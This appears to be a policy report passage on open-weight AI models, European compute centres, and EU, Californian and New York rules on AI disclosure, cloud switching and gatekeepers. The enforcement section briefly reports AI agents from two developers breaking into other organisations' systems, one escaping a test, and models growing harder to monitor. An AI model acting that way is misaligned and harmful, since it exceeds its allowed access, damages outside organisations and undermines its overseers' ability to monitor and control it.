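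On 24 July, a few days before Anthropic's statement, a large group of technology companies argued in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Hugging Face's experience supports this. The companies also argued that more people can find and repair weaknesses in an open model, and that closed models can be stolen, misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in open models, including DoorDash, which uses them, and Nvidia, which sells chips to run them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because its main products compete with open models.

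In its response to the letter, Anthropic agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that they generally help defenders more than attackers. Its example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences took years. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* made a similar point about hacking, noting that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

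The balance therefore depends on what a model can do. A model that drafts letters gives criminals little they don't already have, while one that can design a dangerous virus could do irreversible harm. Anthropic opposed a general ban and proposed compulsory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models. These tests matter more for open weights, because a developer that discovers a danger after release can add a filter to a closed model but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. An American rule would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its model abroad, so Anthropic wants testing to be global.

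### Switzerland's Apertus and Europe's computing centres

A public model could give users an alternative to American and Chinese companies. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter versions. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions from training and the scripts for preparing the data. These let researchers study how the model learned as well as how it behaves, and a user could in principle keep developing it if the Swiss institutions stopped.

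Apertus is much smaller than the leading models. Even its larger version has only one-fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Size alone does not determine quality, but every leading open-weight model that Raschka names comes from a company. The House investigation found that firms chose Chinese models for their low cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, so fewer firms will choose a public model that offers only low cost and flexibility. Such a model is better suited to research, and to public services that need to document their software more than they need the strongest model. A hospital could use one for simple letters if the model passed the same tests as competing models.

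A rich country can afford to train a modest model, such as IBM's Granite 3.3. Keeping up with the frontier costs far more, and governments would have to pay again for each new generation of models.

The European Union is concentrating on computing capacity. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion in total. That is roughly what Anthropic would spend on computing and infrastructure in a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The money could support several serious developers and many researchers, but probably not a European competitor to every American frontier company.

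Such centres could reduce dependence on American cloud companies, since European firms could train models there or run open-weight ones. They would do less to reduce dependence on American chips. If the centres bought chips from Nvidia, the US government could still restrict later deliveries, although machines already in Europe would keep working for some years. The centres would do little for competition if companies could not get enough computing time, or if the machines were out of date by the time the centres opened.

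Public ownership can replace dependence on a company with dependence on a state. A government could stop funding a model after an election, deny computing time to its critics, or press developers to favour official opinions. China already requires developers to show that their models pass its content controls before offering them to the Chinese public. Publishing the weights and training materials, as the Swiss did, limits a government's power because users can check the model and keep a copy. Publication does not protect access to a computing centre, which needs other safeguards, such as published rules for allocating time and an independent body to hear complaints.

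## European rules on disclosure and switching

Developers of closed models decide what to publish and how easily customers can leave, unless the law requires otherwise. Three European Union laws limit these choices. The AI Act requires developers of foundation models to disclose information, the Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers, and the Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on the largest platforms.

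### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The AI Act sets duties for developers of foundation models, which it calls "providers" of "general-purpose AI models". Each duty serves a different audience. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

| What the developer must provide | What it covers | Who sees it |
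|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the developer designed, trained and tested the model, and the computing power and energy it used | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, when they ask |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do, where its training data came from, and how to connect it to other software | Those businesses |
| Summary of training content | The main sources of data, set out on the Commission's template | The public |
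| Reports of serious incidents (models posing systemic risk only) | What went wrong and what the developer did about it | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Every developer also needs a policy for complying with copyright law. Those that release a model's weights under a free licence can skip the first two documents, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

A model counts as posing a systemic risk if it could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, which include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

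The public therefore sees the least, and customers may not see much more. If the hypothetical hospital were in the EU, the developer's documentation would go to the software firm that built the letter-drafting tool, and the firm would not have to pass it on. Seeing it might help the hospital rule out an unsuitable model early, but the hospital would still have to pay doctors to test the others.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many developers had provided only sketchy information for the training summary by August 2026, or none. Even a complete summary would leave a lot out. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of a dataset's contents does not reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. For example, a summary might disclose that a developer used medical websites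 but not that it filtered out pages with long tables, which could explain why the model misreads lists of medicines.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with more detailed commitments. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that it meets the same legal duties some other way.

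By the time the duties began, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because the index came out only months after the Code and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

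### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, but not its rules on foundation models. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine. The AI Office's powers over model developers took effect on schedule.

The Commission's formal powers are considerable. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint others to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes further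 rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give the Commission's experts access. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable power.

So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

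The harder test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

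Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases, because it exempts research and testing, and at least one of the agents escaped from a test. If the exemption covers such tests, Europe's disclosure rules would not apply to some of the most dangerous activity of the most advanced developers. They also might not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research and never sells.

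Verification is another weakness. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The AI Office has limited staff for this. Before it gained its powers, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's Pisonero Hernández.

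Even an office with more staff would judge developers partly by their own standards. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Suppose two developers each report that their model passed a hacking test, but one stopped after 20 attempts and the other after 2,000. The first developer's result is much weaker evidence. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to make them.

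### California and New York

Two American states have passed disclosure laws that are narrower than the AI Act but cover one thing it may miss. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million.

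Both laws require these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. The public therefore gets more safety information under the state laws than under the AI Act, which requires developers to send most of it to the regulator. Under SB 53, developers must also publish a report with each new model that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

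California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires a report within 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in its financial regulator.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research would still have to assess that use. But the summaries are confidential, so customers and outside researchers would not see them.

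Maximum fines in California and New York are much lower than in the EU. California's is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion for a developer with revenue of $40 billion. Neither state law requires documentation for businesses that build on a model or helps customers switch. American federal purchasing terms address portability, but only in the government's own contracts.

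A separate California law, AB 2013, requires summaries of training data. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset xAI used and when it collected the data, but not whether the dataset contained a particular drawing (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI is challenging the law. A judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues, and in November xAI asked a federal appeals court to overturn that decision.

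### The right to switch cloud services

Disclosure can help customers decide whether to leave a supplier, and the EU's Data Act is meant to make leaving easier. Since September 2025, its switching rules have applied to "data processing services", which cover most software and computing power that companies rent over the internet. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that suppliers must remove commercial, technical and contractual barriers that stop customers from leaving.

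Suppose a Dutch insurer uses a closed model, through a cloud service, to draft replies to claims. On 1 February it gives notice that it is switching to a rival. The supplier can require at most two months' notice, so the transfer starts by 1 April. The supplier then normally has 30 days, until 1 May, to complete the transfer, and must keep the service running and give reasonable help in the meantime. After that, the insurer can retrieve its data for at least another 30 days, until 31 May. If a 30-day transfer is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months, until 1 November.

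The right does not fully apply to services offered for a short test, or to those whose main features the supplier built for a single customer and does not sell widely, according to DLA Piper (2025). The insurer must also be moving to its own machines or to a service of the "same type", according to Mondaq. Replacing one hosted model with another probably meets that condition, but replacing a complete claims-handling product with just a model might not.

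Suppliers may still charge for the switch itself, but only what it costs them. Under the Data Act as adopted in 2023, these charges must end on 12 January 2027. The ban matters much less to users of language models than to companies that store large files. If the insurer has 10 million conversations of 10 kilobytes each, transferring those 100 gigabytes at €0.08 a gigabyte would cost €8. A television company with two million gigabytes of video would pay €160,000 at the same rate.

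A penalty for ending a contract early could cost the insurer far more. The Data Act still allows proportionate penalties, according to Deloitte Legal. If the insurer had €600,000 left to pay on a three-year contract and the penalty was 20%, it would owe €120,000, even though the law lets it leave after two months' notice.

### What the insurer can take with it

The law clearly covers most of the insurer's data. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes "exportable data" as data generated by the customer's use of the service, which would include the claims the insurer sent to the model and the replies it received. The contract must list everything the customer can export. Suppliers can hold back data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets, but doing so must not impede or delay the switch.

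Prompts that the insurer wrote and stored with the supplier are probably covered too, because the Data Act lets customers take their "digital assets", which the law firm Taylor Wessing interprets as content and intellectual property that the customer uploaded. Coverage is less certain for prompts written by a consultancy, because the exclusion for intellectual property also protects third parties. In either case, the law guarantees only a copy of the text, and the customer would have to test every prompt again on the new model.

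Customised models are the hardest case. Suppose the insurer uploaded 50,000 past claims and the supplier used them to adjust the model's parameters. The insurer can take back the claims, but it is unclear whether it can also take the adjusted parameters. The insurer could argue that its own use of the service produced them. The supplier could answer that releasing them would reveal its trade secrets, because most of the values come from the original model. The supplier may have stored the adjustments in a small separate file, but that file would be useless without the original model.

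In practice, the insurer would use the 50,000 claims to customise the rival model and pay for the training again. If the service had used an open-weight model, the insurer could download the original model and would need only the adjustments from the supplier. The supplier would also find it harder to argue that the adjustments revealed a secret.

The law helps least with software connections. The insurer already owns the code that links its claims system to the model, so it has nothing to export, but the code may not work with the rival's model. The Data Act requires suppliers to provide open interfaces, which let programs exchange data, but it does not require two suppliers' models to accept the same commands or behave the same way. Only suppliers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must help a customer get comparable results after the move. If the insurer built automated workflows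 with the supplier's own tools, it may be able to export a description of them that no other supplier's system can run.

The Data Act therefore guarantees the insurer its data and a date by which it can leave, but most of the switching cost remains. Free data transfer would not reduce the hypothetical hospital's bill for testing, new connections and retraining. The Act helps more when a supplier is uncooperative or a contract would otherwise bind the customer for years. It would not have helped anyone during the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

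### Amazon and Microsoft become cloud gatekeepers

The Data Act covers cloud services of every size, while the Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. On 18 November 2025, the Commission opened two inquiries into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, and a third into whether the DMA's rules suit cloud services.

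Neither service met the DMA's usual thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most cloud customers are organisations with a single contract, which makes individual users hard to count. But the DMA also lets the Commission designate a company for other reasons, including lock-in and switching costs.

In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) found that AWS and Azure appeared to benefit from both. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in organisations' choice of cloud provider, and that the two companies seemed to keep much of the resulting demand within their own services. For example, a company might choose Azure for OpenAI's models, then store its data there and find it harder to leave. This is the best official evidence so far that foundation models can strengthen lock-in to a cloud provider,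 although the Commission did not estimate by how much.

The Commission designated both services on 8 December 2026, and they have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, identifies two rules that could help customers. One bans gatekeepers from restricting users' ability to switch between software services offered through their platform. The other requires continuous, real-time access to data, so a customer could keep an up-to-date copy with another provider before deciding to move. Gatekeepers that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

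Kirkwood adds that few of the DMA's other rules were written with cloud services in mind, and the third inquiry is still open. The designation does not make Azure's models work on AWS. It may help firms that want to use a rival's model or software within Azure more than it helps those that want to leave Azure.

The Commission started with the two largest cloud providers, AWS, which has about 28% of the world market, and Azure, which has 21%. Its inquiries did not include Google Cloud, which has 14%. Microsoft objected that ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini would tilt the market, as Foo reported for Reuters. Microsoft has an obvious interest in seeing its rival regulated too, but its complaint has some merit because Gemini was available only through Google's own cloud.

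### Whether the rules could cause lock-in themselves

Regulation can entrench large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If documentation and legal advice cost €1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a developer that earns €10 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns €10 billion. The maximum fine can also weigh more heavily on small developers, because it is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €100 million, the maximum is 15% of revenue. The Data Act's switching rules make no exception for small suppliers, as Pinsent Masons notes.

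The AI Act reserves its most expensive duties for models that need enormous computing power. A company that can afford to train one can usually afford to comply, and the cost of chips keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance. Small cloud providers have a better case for an exemption, but they also benefit from the switching rules because they stand to gain more customers than they lose. Better documentation could also help small developers if it allowed buyers to compare an unfamiliar model with a well-known one. On balance, compliance costs appear to give large firms a modest advantage but not to be a main cause of their position.

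Enforcement could also leave customers with fewer models. In September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. For a European business, a recall would have much the same effect as the American order in June. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and to rehearse using an alternative. Customers might get warning, because the Commission normally holds talks with the developer before it issues an order.

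Critics also argue that disclosure is of little use without access to the model. A training summary cannot reveal a planted objective, and a company's description of its tests does not let anyone repeat them. The AI Act partly addresses this by giving the Commission's experts a right to examine models. But their findings help customers only if the Commission publishes them or makes the developer fix the problems they identify. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would give closer access to officials but not to independent researchers.

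Rules can also outlast the technology they were written for. The DMA's thresholds suited social networks and app stores, which have millions of individual users, so the Commission needed a year-long inquiry to apply the law to cloud services. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations may also become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold could become as dangerous as one above it is today. The Commission can change the threshold or classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but officials have to notice the problem first.

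The same danger affects the most obvious improvement to the Data Act, a standard way for software to communicate with any model. The standard would reduce the insurer's cost of changing suppliers, because the same code would work with each of them. But if it assumed that models take in text and return text, a new kind of AI that worked differently would start at a disadvantage, and customers would find it harder to leave the technology that all the suppliers share.
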